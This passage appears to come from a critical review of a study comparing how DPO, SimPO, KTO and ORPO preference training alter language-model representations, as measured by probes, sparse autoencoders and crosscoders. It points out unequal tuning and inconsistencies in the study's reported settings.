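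The comparison between DPO and SimPO is cleaner because both used the same preference data and learning rate. DPO lowered probe accuracy on two of the three models, while SimPO left it unchanged on all three. Sinha and colleagues suggest that directly optimising the difference between two log-probabilities damages the representation, whereas SimPO uses the difference to improve the model iteratively. But SimPO also directly optimises such a difference, on fixed data. Its weight ratio is close to DPO's when the responses have similar lengths, so the weights don't obviously explain the different results.

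The tuning was too unequal to attribute the differences in results to the loss functions. Each method was run with only one setting, and ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, SimPO and KTO. Those three used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of what Karouzos and colleagues used for DPO with LoRA. Their MT-Bench scores stayed within 0.3 points of the starting models', perhaps because training had changed the models so little. ORPO's collapse on Llama may also be due to its settings or a fault in the run.

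Sinha and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They tracked one highly active feature in each model family. ORPO weakened that feature in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. They report a dictionary of 4,096 features, but the three features are numbered 6910, 10154 and 15132, so the reported settings cannot be complete.

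A related tool, the crosscoder, learns one set of features shared by the models before and after training. Sinha and colleagues report that DPO rotated many shared features and ORPO weakened many, while KTO's changes made preferences easier to read. They required a crosscoder to explain at least 75% of the variance in both models, but on Llama the KTO and ORPO crosscoders explained only 71% and 69% of the variance in the starting model. Those two also used much later layers than the others, so some of the differences may come from the choice of layer rather than the loss.

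They did not alter any features to see whether the answers changed, and they describe their evidence as diagnostic, not causal. A better test of whether the losses produce different representations would be to tune each loss, then probe the DPO, SimPO and KTO models on the same pairs and layers.
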